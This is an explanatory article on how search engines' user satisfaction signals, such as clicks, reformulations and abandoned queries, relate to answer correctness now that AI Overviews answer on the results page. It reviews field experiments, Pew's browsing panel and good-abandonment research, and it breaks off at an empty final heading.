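# Interpreting user satisfaction signals when search engines answer on the results page

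## Search logs, satisfaction and correctness

User satisfaction signals are the data search companies use to estimate whether a search went well. Most record behaviour, such as which links people click, how long they stay on a page and whether they search again. A few are opinions, such as a thumbs-up or a reply to a survey question. Search companies also use these signals to rank results and to choose between versions of their products. The usual ways of interpreting them developed when results pages (the pages a search engine returns for queries) consisted mostly of links to other websites.

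Many results pages now open with an inline generative answer, text that a language model writes in reply to the query. If a searcher reads the answer and leaves, the log shows a query with nothing after it. The log would look the same if the answer had been wrong or the searcher had not looked at it.

### One search in the log

Suppose someone searches for "chicken safe internal temperature". The engine records the query, the time, the links it showed and their order, and any advertisements or answers around them. Nine seconds later the searcher clicks the third link, and twelve seconds after that she is back on the results page. She then types "chicken thigh temperature fahrenheit", clicks the top result and does not return. After 30 minutes without activity, the engine closes the session, which is one person's run of searches. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, a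 Microsoft paper by Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), calls that cut-off a standard industry convention.

Each event has a traditional reading. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, collect several of them from earlier research:

- A click, above all on the top result, is a good sign.
- A long dwell time (the time spent on a clicked page) is another, and the usual threshold is 30 seconds. A quick return to the results page counts against the page she left.
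- A reformulation, which is a new query that revises an earlier one for the same need, suggests dissatisfaction if it comes soon and resembles the first.
- A last click with no return suggests that she found what she wanted.
- Abandonment, a query after which the searcher clicks nothing on the results page, suggests that nothing there was worth clicking.

By these rules, the kitchen search began badly and ended well, but they are only rules of thumb. The third page may have had the number in its first line, so that twelve seconds was enough to find it, and the second query may have been a new question about thighs. Researchers knew of exceptions to the abandonment rule long before generative answers, and call them good abandonment.

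Search companies accept the ambiguity because the alternatives are slow and produce little data. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* gives an estimate of 14 billion Google queries a day, each of which leaves a record at almost no extra cost. By contrast, Wang and colleagues collected 554 query records from 31 participants in a laboratory study where people gave a rating after every query. There is also evidence for placing some trust in behaviour. The Microsoft paper *A Task Level User Satisfaction Metric and its Application on Improving Relevance* describes models trained on explicit judgements of satisfaction to predict it from behaviour. On millions of real queries, they outperformed several other measures of search quality.

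The third attraction of behavioural signals is that they can be used in randomized experiments, or A/B tests, because the engine can compute them for every search. The engine assigns searchers at random to the current version or a changed one and compares the averages. Because chance alone decided who saw which version, a difference too large for chance must come from the change. Such experiments are routine, and Hwang and colleagues draw on about 4,000 from production. An experiment can establish that the new version caused a fall in clicks, but we still need to know what a click meant to judge whether the fall is good.

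### From the weather box to the AI Overview

Answers on the results page are older than language models. The first were boxes for weather, currency conversion or sports scores, which the engine filled from structured data. Knowledge panels did the same for facts about people and places. Extracted snippets, which Google calls "featured snippets", came next. For these, the engine copies a passage word for word from one website, whether or not it is correct, and puts it above the ordinary results with a link to the page.

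Google used language models in Search before it began showing generated answers. Its overview of the Search Generative Experience (Google, 2023) describes how BERT helped Search interpret words in context and how a later model, MUM, was used in dozens of features. The Search Generative Experience was the 2023 trial in which Google began to show generated answers. In May 2024, the company released them as AI Overviews, which it announced in *Generative AI in Search*. The trial had included a conversational mode, which TechTarget notes Google removed from AI Overviews. Searchers can now type a follow-up under an overview and continue in AI Mode, Google's conversational search interface, where a generated reply replaces the list of links.

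An AI Overview is Google's inline generative answer, though some papers, including Wang and colleagues', use the term for any search engine's version. Google does not show one for every query. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the company aims to show them where generated text adds something to the ordinary results and its systems have high confidence in the text's quality, and it tries to avoid highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics.

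When an overview does appear, a version of Google's Gemini model that the company customized for Search has written it, in steps that Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, reproduces from Google's documentation:

1. The ranking systems retrieve results for the query, check their relevance and pass excerpts from them to the model.
2. The model may run related searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's guide for website owners gives the example of "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", which might set off searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".
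3. The model composes a response from what these searches found (this is "grounding") and then links to pages that support it ("corroboration").
4. The display systems choose which links to show and in what form: small icons within the text, grouped source cards or an expandable carousel.

Step 3 is the new one. A snippet could repeat a website's mistake, but a model that merges several pages can also make a mistake that isn't on any of them.

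The answer may also cite sources that are not in the list of results below it. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that 29.8% of the web domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

The overview usually sits at the top of the page, often cut short behind a "Show more" button, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons at the bottom. Google warns on its help page that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and says it uses people's interactions with them to develop the feature. If a searcher clicks only "Show more", the search is still a zero-click search, meaning it had no click to an outside site, but it is not abandoned in the strict sense because the searcher clicked on the page.

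The design of AI Overviews also keeps changing. Southern's *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (2026) reported that custom visual layouts and interactive tools began to appear in overviews in August 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026) for 24 November cites data showing that the first link within the text now appears in the first third of the answer about 50% of the time, down from more than 75% a few months earlier. A change like that could plausibly reduce clicks even if the answers stayed just as good.

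The share of searches that show an overview depends heavily on which queries are sampled. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* for October 26, 2026 put the share at over 80% of searches, based on data from three search-marketing firms. The two figures are half a year apart and based on different queries, and neither comes from a random sample of all searches. The number of people who use overviews is less disputed. Google's own count, which Xu and colleagues cite, is more than 2 billion users.

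### Four things "it worked" can mean

The US Department of Agriculture recommends cooking chicken to 165°F (74°C). Suppose the inline answer gives 145°F, the department's figure for steaks and pork chops.

*Satisfaction* is the searcher's own judgement that the search met her need. She wanted a number and got one, so she is probably satisfied.

*Success* is the same judgement made by another person or a model from the record of the search. The judges in Hwang and colleagues' study watch recordings of whole sessions and decide whether each one succeeded, without asking the searcher. A judge who sees a searcher read the answer and stop may well mark the session a success.

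*Correctness* is whether the answer's claims are true, whatever she thinks of them. 145°F is wrong for chicken.

*Faithfulness*, or groundedness, is whether the sources an answer uses support its claims. An answer can be faithful without being correct, or correct without being faithful. If the cited page gives 145°F for pork and the model applies that number to chicken, the answer is unfaithful and wrong. If the cited page is a recipe blog that gives 145°F for chicken, the answer is faithful but still wrong. An answer of 165°F that links to a page that never mentions temperature is correct but unfaithful. So when Xu and colleagues report that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in overviews, that figure measures faithfulness, not how many claims were false.

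Satisfaction and correctness together give four cases:

| | Answer correct | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Searcher satisfied** | Reads 165°F, believes it, starts cooking | Reads 145°F, believes it, starts cooking |
| **Searcher not satisfied** | Reads 165°F, wanted Celsius or doubts the figure, searches again | Reads 145°F, remembers a higher number, searches again |

Satisfied searchers who received a wrong answer are hard to identify because their logs look the same as those of satisfied searchers who received a right one. Both show a query, a pause and no further activity. Any consequences of the mistake occur away from the search engine, which has no record of them. A dissatisfied searcher tends to leave a trace, but an engineer who finds it cannot tell straight away whether the answer was wrong or merely in the wrong units.

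Mismatches of this kind predate generated text. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *"Satisfaction with Failure" or "Unsatisfied Success"*, studied how often search success and user satisfaction differ. Matsumura (2018), in a slide presentation of the same name, reports that in 28.3% of cases the search failed but the searcher was satisfied, and in another 12.0% it succeeded but the searcher was unsatisfied. These figures are second-hand, and a failed search is not quite the same as a false answer. But if they are roughly right, satisfaction was a poor proxy for success even when people were reading ordinary web pages.

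Users can report higher satisfaction even when some answers are wrong. In a May 2024 post about AI Overviews, Google (2024) said that user feedback showed higher satisfaction with search results, and in the next paragraph discussed the "odd and erroneous overviews" that people had been sharing that week. Most of the answers may have been fine, and some of the people who got bad ones may have been happy with them.

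### How much a signal tells about correctness

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. It compares how often a signal occurs after correct answers with how often it occurs after wrong ones:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{correct})}{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Multiplying the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio gives the odds after seeing the signal. A ratio above 1 therefore raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 means that the signal provides no information about correctness.

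The numbers in this example are invented. A search engine shows inline answers for 2,000 searches, of which 1,800 are correct and 200 are wrong, so the odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1. The wrong answers read about as well as the correct ones, so 90% of searchers are satisfied with a correct answer and 85% with a wrong one. The signal is a search that ends with no click and no further query. This happens with 80% of satisfied searchers and 10% of unsatisfied ones, who give up. It is an excellent sign of satisfaction because it is eight times as common among satisfied searchers.

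Of the 1,800 searchers who get a correct answer, 1,620 are satisfied and 180 are not. 1,296 of the satisfied searchers and 18 of the others stop searching, which is 1,314 in total, or 73%. Of the 200 who get a wrong answer, 170 are satisfied and 30 are not, and 136 of the satisfied searchers and 3 of the others stop, which is 139 in total, or 69.5%. The likelihood ratio is 0.73 / 0.695, or about 1.05, so seeing a search stop raises the probability that the answer was correct from 90% to 90.4%.

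Now suppose that 81 of the searchers with correct answers and 27 of those with wrong ones type a revised query within a minute. The rates are 4.5% and 13.5%, a ratio of one third, so a quick reformulation lowers the odds that the answer was correct from 9:1 to 3:1. Of the two signals, quick reformulation is much more informative. Even so, 81 of the 108 answers followed by a quick reformulation are correct, and 173 of the 200 wrong answers are not followed by one.

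## Click-through when the answer is on the results page

Search engineers wanted to use clicks instead of human relevance judgements, which are slower to collect because someone has to read each page and decide whether it is relevant to a query. To test how well clicks could do this, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they searched and compared their clicks with human relevance judgements. They concluded that clicks are "informative but biased". The best-known bias is position bias, the tendency to click links near the top more often than equally relevant links further down. People read from the top and tend to trust the engine's order, so a link's click-through rate (here, the share of its appearances that lead to a click) partly reflects its position.

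Clicks are more reliable for comparing results than for judging a single result. If a searcher skips two links and clicks the third, she probably saw all three and preferred the third, though it may still have been a poor page. Joachims and colleagues found that preferences inferred this way were reasonably accurate on average. Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that they also held between results from different queries in a chain of reformulations.

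In *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?*, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims (2008) used clicks to evaluate whole rankings rather than single links, on the live search engine of an archive of research papers. An ordinary A/B test of two rankings compares totals such as clicks per query. With interleaving, everyone sees one list merged from both rankings, and the engineer counts how many of the clicked links came from each. They found interleaving substantially more accurate and more sensitive. The main reason, according to the blog post *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), is that it gives searchers the easier task of expressing a relative preference.

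An AI Overview doesn't fit this scheme. It draws attention away from the links, but a searcher can get what she needs from it without clicking, so its successes appear in the click data only as fewer clicks on the links. Engineers also can't interleave a paragraph with a list of links, so they are left with A/B comparisons of totals, which was the weaker method even for links.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate by the research firm SparkToro that as many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to an outside website. The estimate doesn't show how many of those searches would have ended without a click even if no overview had appeared.

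### An experiment that hid the overview

Google could find out by switching overviews off for a random sample of users. Outsiders can't do that, so for *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that recorded people's searches and clicks and could alter Google's results page as it loaded.

The researchers recruited participants in the United States in January 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension also checked their previous 20 days of browsing, to exclude people who rarely searched or used the computer mostly for surveys. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening, 1,065 entered the study, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*. The researchers removed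 19 people who rated search quality for Google, because their searches were probably unlike other people's.

The software then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. A control group of 396 people saw Google's usual page. For another 374, the extension deleted any overview and moved the remaining results up. The other 295 got AI Mode for every search, and so many of them dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat that group as exploratory. The groups were similar in age, sex, earlier browsing and trust in AI. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in each of the two main groups said they had noticed no change to the page or weren't sure.

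The two main groups made 70,132 searches in two weeks. Google tried to show an overview for about 42% of queries, and the extension recorded this even when it hid the overview. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the groups on those queries. They used the other 58% as a placebo test, because the extension had nothing to remove from those pages. If the hidden-overview group had clicked much more there too, the cause would have to be something other than the overview.

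Agarwal and Sen posted a draft in April 2026 and revised it in June. The revision, as PPC Land describes it, counts 68,089 searches, and its main figures differ slightly:

| Queries for which Google had an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outside clicks per search, April draft | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Outside clicks per search, June revision | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, April draft | 72% | 54% |
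| Zero-click searches, June revision | 73% | 54% |

In *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, Agarwal (2026) estimates that AI Overviews reduce outside clicks by 39.8% and increase zero-click searches by 34.5%. These figures come from the abstract for a July seminar. The April draft gave 38% and 33%. For placebo queries, the April draft reports 0.63 clicks per search in the control group and 0.66 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

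This study counts only clicks on unpaid links as "outside clicks", so a search that ended with a click on an advertisement counts as zero-click even though it led to an outside website. This can affect only a few searches, because people clicked advertisements about 0.02 times per search on these pages, whether or not they saw the overview.

In the table, 27% of searches with the overview had at least one outside click, and the average was 0.37 clicks per search, which works out to 1.37 clicks per search that had any. Without the overview, 46% had at least one and the average was 0.62, which works out to 1.35. Searches that led to any clicks had about the same number with or without the overview, so nearly all the loss came from searches that went from some clicks to none.

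The loss was concentrated in informational queries, where someone wants to learn something. These made up 71% of searches in the June revision, and hiding the overview added 0.26 clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear effect for navigational queries, where someone wants a particular website, or for transactional queries, where someone wants to buy or do something. Both types were less common, so their estimates are noisier.

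After the two weeks, participants could uninstall the extension, and about 60% kept it. The researchers then swapped the groups, hiding overviews from people who had been seeing them and restoring them for the others. Sen told Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that clicks on ordinary links again rose when overviews were hidden.

### Where the overview sits

Almost the whole effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, which made up more than 80% of overviews in the April draft and more than 87% in the June revision. For queries with an overview at the top, people made 0.32 outside clicks per search when they saw it and 0.60 when the extension hid it. When the overview was lower on the page, they made 0.68 and 0.69, respectively.

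Agarwal and Sen did not assign the overview's position at random, so they warn against concluding that Google could give websites their clicks back by moving it down. Google chose the positions, and it may put an overview lower down for queries where people want a website whatever the overview contains.

The effect of an overview at the top of the page is also hard to interpret because hiding it both removed an answer and moved every link up. Position bias alone would lead us to expect more clicks when links move up. The first link gained most, going from 0.12 clicks per search to 0.23, but this fits either explanation. The overview may have satisfied some people who would otherwise have clicked that link, and pushed it too far down the page for others to see. A researcher could separate the two effects by replacing the overview with an equally tall block of useless text.

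### How many zero-click searches the overview causes

Take 100 searches for which Google has an overview. On the June figures, 73 end without an outside click if the overview appears, and 54 do if it is hidden. Suppose that an overview can remove a click but never add one. Then the 54 searches that would have had no click anyway are all among the 73, and the overview accounts for the other 19:

$$\frac{0.73 - 0.54}{0.73} \approx 0.26$$

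In the April figures, the proportion is 18 of 72, or a quarter. So for a zero-click search in the log that showed an overview, the odds are about three to one that the searcher would not have clicked even without the overview.

Overviews contain links that can themselves be clicked, so the supposition isn't quite true. If an overview adds a click to 2 searches in 100 that would otherwise have had none, it must remove clicks from 21 others to produce the same totals. Agarwal and Sen report in a later article that links inside overviews received only about 8% of clicks, so the correction is probably small, but it can only increase the overview's share.

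The placebo queries may justify a correction in the other direction. Their zero-click rate was 50% in the control group and 47% in the hidden-overview group. This gap could be due to chance, but if it reflects a real difference between the people in the two groups, we should subtract it from the April effect. The effect would then be 15 points instead of 18, and the overview would account for about a fifth of the zero-click searches.

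The effect is smaller across all searches because most queries had no overview. An effect of 18 points on 42% of queries comes to 7.6 points overall. The control group's zero-click rate for all its searches was 60%, so overviews account for about one in eight zero-click searches. The rest have other causes, including the weather boxes and snippets that Google already had, and searchers who gave up.

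None of this identifies the 19 searches individually or shows that the overview left the other 54 people unaffected. Some of them would have read a snippet and left if there had been no overview. They may have read the overview instead and come away better or worse informed, but the log would contain no click in either case.

### Equal satisfaction

After participants were paid, Agarwal and Sen asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, their overall satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. More than 90% responded. The averages were 4.0 or 4.1 on every question in both main groups. The June revision, as quoted by PPC Land, calls the differences "precisely estimated nulls", meaning close to zero with little room for error. People in the AI Mode arm gave scores about a point lower, so the questions could detect a large change.

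An opinion piece by Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, is headlined with the claim that overviews "Give Users Nothing". A rough calculation shows that the survey can't support a claim that strong. Control users made about 98 searches each in the two weeks. Google had an overview for about 40 of them and, by the estimate above, the overview removed the clicks from seven or eight. If each of those seven or eight searches was better by a full point out of five, which would be a big improvement, the average over all 98 would rise by less than 0.1. With a few hundred people in each group, a survey could easily miss that, even if people could average two weeks of searches in their heads.

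Agarwal made a similar point to Seufert. He said that an overview might make a search slightly more convenient, but not in a way people remember two weeks later. He also suggested that people use an overview because it is in the most prominent place, and are equally happy to visit websites without one. Both explanations are consistent with the scores.

The opposite mistake is to treat missing clicks as proof that users were satisfied. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, a summary on the Indian School of Business website, reports that Agarwal and Sen found "users were content with the answers on Google's own page". But the experiment has no satisfaction ratings for individual searches. It showed that people clicked less when they saw an overview, and that two weeks later they were about as satisfied with Google as people who had not seen one. Some of the 19 people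 in our example may have left satisfied, and others with only half an answer.

The researchers also did not check whether the overviews were true. A control user who read 145°F for chicken in an overview might rate Google as highly as someone in the other group who clicked through to a page that gave 165°F. Equal satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether the overviews were more accurate than the websites people would have visited, less accurate, or equally accurate.

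The sample was also limited to people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and had agreed to let researchers record their browsing. The effect might well be larger on phones, where an overview can fill most of the first screen. Before the trial, Agarwal and Sen (2026, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*) registered a plan that listed clicks as a primary outcome and the survey as a secondary one. They had planned for about 1,500 participants and got 1,065.

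A second field experiment had a similar result but a serious technical fault. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Northeastern University tracked 1,100 people for a week and published the study in August 2026. Removing overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside click by 8.8 percentage points, according to Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals*. People's opinions of Google Search did not detectably change. But Google altered the code of its results page during the week, and the extension used to hide overviews stopped recognising them. Search Engine Journal's *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* reports that the extension hid 90% of overviews on the first day, none by the end and 51.1% overall. This makes the rise in clicks more striking but weakens the finding on opinions, because the people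 who were supposed to see no overviews saw about half of them.

### What Pew's browsing panel adds

The most widely quoted figures on overviews and clicks come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues describe the method in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). They observed 900 US adults without altering anyone's results page. The participants came from a panel that the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by sampling home addresses, which makes them more representative of the country than volunteers from a research website.

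The panelists installed tracking software on their own devices, and in March 2025 they made 68,879 distinct Google searches. The software recorded the addresses of the pages they visited but not the contents, so on 10 and 11 April the researchers loaded the results page for each search again and noted whether it had an overview. About 18% of searches did, and Pew Research Center reports that 58% of panelists encountered at least one during the month.

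The researchers then looked at each person's next action after a results page:

| Next action | Page with an overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of visits | 16% of visits |

Chapekis and colleagues counted a browsing session as ended if the person left the browser for five seconds or more, so even a short break counted. That would include people who had their answer, people who had given up and people who had switched to another app to reply to a message.

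Pew's 1% for cited sources is a share of visits to pages with an overview, while the 8% that Agarwal and Sen found is a share of clicks. The two can't be compared directly, although Sen told Seufert that the 8% was the higher figure. If 8% of Pew's visits led to a click on a result and 1% to a click on a cited source, then cited sources received about one click in nine. Allowing for rounding, the studies roughly agree.

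Pew's click rates are also far below those in the experiment, where 27% of searches with an overview led to an outside click. This is probably partly because Pew counted only the next page a person visited, and counted each return to a results page as a new visit. The studies are also ten months apart. Only the differences within each study are useful here.

Google objected to Pew's study, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. One real weakness is the delay, because a page that had an overview in April may not have had one in March, or vice versa. If such errors were random, they would mix the two groups and make the difference between them look smaller than it was.

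A more basic problem is that the pages with overviews came from different kinds of queries than the pages without. Longer queries and queries phrased as questions were more likely to get an overview. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" may need only one number, so she is less likely to click than someone who types her bank's name to reach its website, whether or not Google shows an overview. Comparing click rates between the two groups of pages therefore mixes the effect of the overview with the effect of the query.

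Chapekis and colleagues tried to remove the second effect with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how clicks vary with an overview while holding other recorded features fixed. These features included query length, whether the query was a question, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each panelist's general tendency to click. For the model's baseline type of query, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when an overview appeared, much as in the raw figures. The regression couldn't adjust for whether the searcher wanted one fact or a long article, because the researchers had no measure of this, and they make no causal claim.

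We can use Agarwal and Sen's data to estimate how much this matters. If we compare pages in their control group as Pew did, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a click, compared with 50% of the rest, a gap of 22 points. The experiment estimated the overview's own effect at 18 points. The simple comparison is about a fifth too high because queries that attract overviews are less likely to lead to a click even when the overview is hidden. The error is modest in this sample, which we know only because of the experiment, and it could be larger for other people or queries.

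### Reading a change in click-through

Suppose that an engineer changes how the overviews work, and that the share of searches with an outside click then falls, rises or stays where it was. Each result could follow from better answers, worse ones or answers of the same quality:

| | Answers improved | Answers equally good | Answers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clicks fall** | The overview now includes a detail that people used to click for | The overview moved to the top of the page | A confident mistake replaced a cautious answer, and people stopped checking |
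| **Clicks stay the same** | 165°F replaced 145°F in the same sentence | The wording changed slightly | 145°F replaced 165°F in the same sentence |
| **Clicks rise** | The overview now cites a page worth reading in full | The links became larger | The overview contradicts itself, and people look elsewhere |

The engineer can rule out some of these explanations. If she assigns searchers at random and changes only the overview's text, keeping its position, length and links fixed, a difference in clicks can't come from the layout. It could still come from a clearer answer or a more persuasive mistake. The middle row is harder to test, because correcting a dangerous number may not change the click-through rate.

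## Good abandonment: searches that succeed without a click

In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54% of the affected searches ended without an outside click even when the overview was hidden. Researchers have tried to determine which such searches succeed since at least 2009, long before results pages included generated text.

Engineers generally used to count an abandoned query as a failure, which is a fair assumption for a page of plain links. *Users, Queries, and Bad Abandonment in Web Search* (Abualsaud, 2021) describes a 2014 experiment in which Wu and others controlled how many of the top links were relevant. About 42% of people abandoned the query when only the first link was relevant, compared with 13% when the top three were and 1.6% when the top five were.

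### Google's estimate from 2009

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda, all of Google, introduced the idea that abandonment could be good. They defined a good abandonment as an abandoned query whose results page met the searcher's need, so that she had no reason to click a result or refine the query.

The queries came from one week of Google's logs in September and October 2008. The sample had 400 phone queries and 400 computer queries from each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China. A query counted as abandoned only if the person neither clicked anything nor searched again for 24 hours.

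This definition is much stricter than the usual one, which requires only that the searcher didn't click. It excludes people who immediately rephrased a failed query, but it also excludes someone who read the forecast at breakfast and looked up a restaurant at lunch, so the sample overrepresents people who search rarely. The percentages therefore don't apply to a log that defines abandonment by clicks alone.

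The researchers couldn't ask the searchers anything, so they judged each query themselves, in two steps. They began with the query alone and asked whether an ideal results page could have met the need. If so, they called it a *potential* good abandonment. They then looked at the page Google returned, and if it seemed to meet the need, they called the query a *likely* good abandonment. These are some of their examples:

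| Query | Could an ideal results page meet the need? | Did Google's page meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 USD in GBP | Yes | Yes |
| taxi fare nyc from la guardia | Yes | No |
| baby come back (song lyrics) | Maybe | Maybe |
| how to ace an amazon phone interview | No | No |

The best-known results of the study are the rates of potential good abandonment, as shares of all abandoned queries:

| | Phones | Computers |
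|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

The figures in this table include the "maybe" queries, and Li and colleagues meant them as an upper bound on what a perfect results page could achieve. The 54.8% for American phones is therefore not the share of abandoned searches that succeeded. Google's actual pages clearly or possibly met the need in 70% of the potential good abandonments on phones and 56% on computers.

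*Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2016), a later Microsoft paper, gives the American figures for likely good abandonment as 36% on phones and 14.3% on computers. These probably include only the clear cases. In every sample, the potential cases that Google's page failed to answer came to no more than about 15% of abandoned queries. Including the "maybe" cases should therefore bring the American phone figure to about 40% or higher.

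Even a "likely" label is a guess about what a stranger wanted. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game in which a team called IUPUI was playing, and he typed "iupui" into his phone just to learn the university's name. The results page showed it, and he put the phone away. He and his colleagues would have labelled that query as a search for the university's website, and so not even a potential good abandonment. The opposite error is just as easy to make. Someone who types "1 USD in GBP" may want the rate her bank will charge, which the currency box doesn't give.

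Most of these queries were for brief pieces of information. On American phones, 42.9% of the potential cases were searches for a local address or phone number, 22.3% were for a short answer to a question, and 11.9% were for a stock price. Weather made up 17.9% on Chinese phones but under 1% on Chinese computers. Li and colleagues suggest that the rates were higher on phones because web pages were slow and awkward to open on them, so people searched for things they could read on the results page. They caution that the higher rates don't mean phone users got better results.

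### What searchers gave as their reasons

Diriye and colleagues (2012), in *Leaving So Soon?*, asked searchers why they had abandoned their queries. They surveyed people about past searches and also collected reasons at the moment of abandonment, before people could forget them. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

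Abualsaud cites the same study as finding that unsatisfactory results caused 41% of abandonments. If the categories don't overlap, satisfied searchers account for at most about 39%. Dan and Davison (2016), in *Measuring and Predicting Search Engine Users' Satisfaction*, reviewed the research on abandonment and put the satisfied share at about 30%. By these estimates, which predate generated answers, roughly a third of abandoned searches had satisfied the searcher.

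The one in five is easy to forget because we tend to imagine that every searcher either succeeds or fails. An engineering note on Wikimedia Phabricator, where the organisation behind Wikipedia tracks its software work, lists possible causes of abandoned searches, including typing accidents, text pasted into the box by mistake, bad guesses at a spelling, spurious requests and users who were satisfied with what they saw. Research reviewed in *What's interrupting your search?* found that people on phones also put off searches because they were travelling or had lost their connection. Except when the user was satisfied, engineers can't judge the quality of the answer from these searches.

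Diriye and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict a searcher's reason for abandoning a query from the query, the results, cursor movements and scrolling, and the rest of the session. *Context-Aware Web Search Abandonment Prediction* (2014) criticised earlier models for leaving out how an abandoned query relates to the person's previous abandonments. Someone who has just abandoned two similar queries is probably struggling to find what they need, even if the third query shows no sign of this by itself.

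### Satisfaction and the phone screen

Williams and colleagues wanted to recognise good abandonment from how searchers used the results page on their phones. They needed examples where someone had already judged whether the searcher was satisfied, and collected these in two ways.

In a user study, 60 people each did five search tasks that a results page might satisfy without a click, such as converting a measurement or finding the score of a recent game. After each task they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as satisfied. The participants' average age was 25.5 and 82% came from computer science, so they were not typical searchers.

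The ratings applied to whole tasks, but the model needed a label for each query. If a person was satisfied with a task, the researchers labelled her last query as satisfied and all earlier ones as dissatisfied. If she was dissatisfied, they labelled all her queries for that task as dissatisfied. After removing incomplete records, they had 461 abandoned queries, 148 of them labelled satisfied.

The other examples came from the logs of a digital assistant in June 2015. Paid judges saw the query, a screenshot of the results page, and the queries before and after it, and estimated whether the searcher was satisfied. The first two judges agreed on 73% of queries. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. The usable sample had 3,489 abandoned queries, and the judges thought 45% of the searchers were satisfied.

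The researchers then computed features from the *viewport*, the part of the page visible on the screen at a given moment. Some describe swiping: how many swipes, how far and how fast. Others estimate how long the searcher read each answer or link. For an answer $e$, the attributed reading time is

$$ART_e = \sum_{v} t_v \times \frac{A_{e,v}}{A_v}$$

where $t_v$ is the time that view $v$ stayed on the screen, $A_{e,v}$ is the area the answer took up in it, and $A_v$ is the area of the whole view. Suppose that an answer fills half the screen for six seconds and then, after a swipe, a quarter of it for four seconds. Its attributed reading time is 3 + 1 = 4 seconds.

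Longer reading of answers was correlated with satisfaction, while more swiping and having more of the ordinary results in view were correlated with dissatisfaction. The correlations were weak. In the user study, total swipe distance had a correlation of −0.10 with satisfaction, and the strongest correlation among the screen features was −0.29. Total time on the results page had no significant correlation with satisfaction in either sample.

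A classifier combined these features with others based on the query and session, such as the length of the query and whether the searcher reformulated it. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that each method labelled correctly:

| Method | User study | Judged log sample |
|---|---|---|
| Call every abandoned query dissatisfied | 68% | 55% |
| Call it satisfied unless a reformulation followed | 61% | 53% |
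| Screen features only | 70% | 64% |
| Query and session features only | 73% | 64% |
| Both kinds of feature | 75% | 68% |

The combined classifier was 75% accurate, compared with 68% for labeling every query dissatisfied. That baseline never identifies a satisfied query, but the classifier found 78% of the satisfied queries and 74% of the dissatisfied ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, was 76%, compared with 50% for the baseline. Still, when the classifier labeled a query satisfied in the user study, it was right only 59% of the time.

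The gap between 73% and 70% in the user study probably makes the query and session features look better than they are. Under the labelling rule, any query with another one after it in the same task was dissatisfied, whatever the person thought of it. A feature that records a reformulation therefore has a head start. In the log sample, judges labelled each query separately, and the screen features did just as well. (The judges could see the next query, though, so some of the head start may remain.)

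The second row of the table is the most relevant to claims about zero-click searches. Its rule labels a query satisfied if the user neither clicked nor reformulated it. Of the queries labeled this way, only 45% were actually satisfied in the user study and 49% in the log sample.

In the user study, answers were the most common source of satisfaction (56%), followed by websites (25%), snippets (11%) and images (7%). In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016) looked more closely at answers, using a commercial search engine's logs and a user study. Simple answers, such as the time in another time zone, led to more satisfaction than complex ones such as news, perhaps because someone who wants the time needs nothing more, while someone reading the news may want the full article.

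### Adding good abandonment to a success metric

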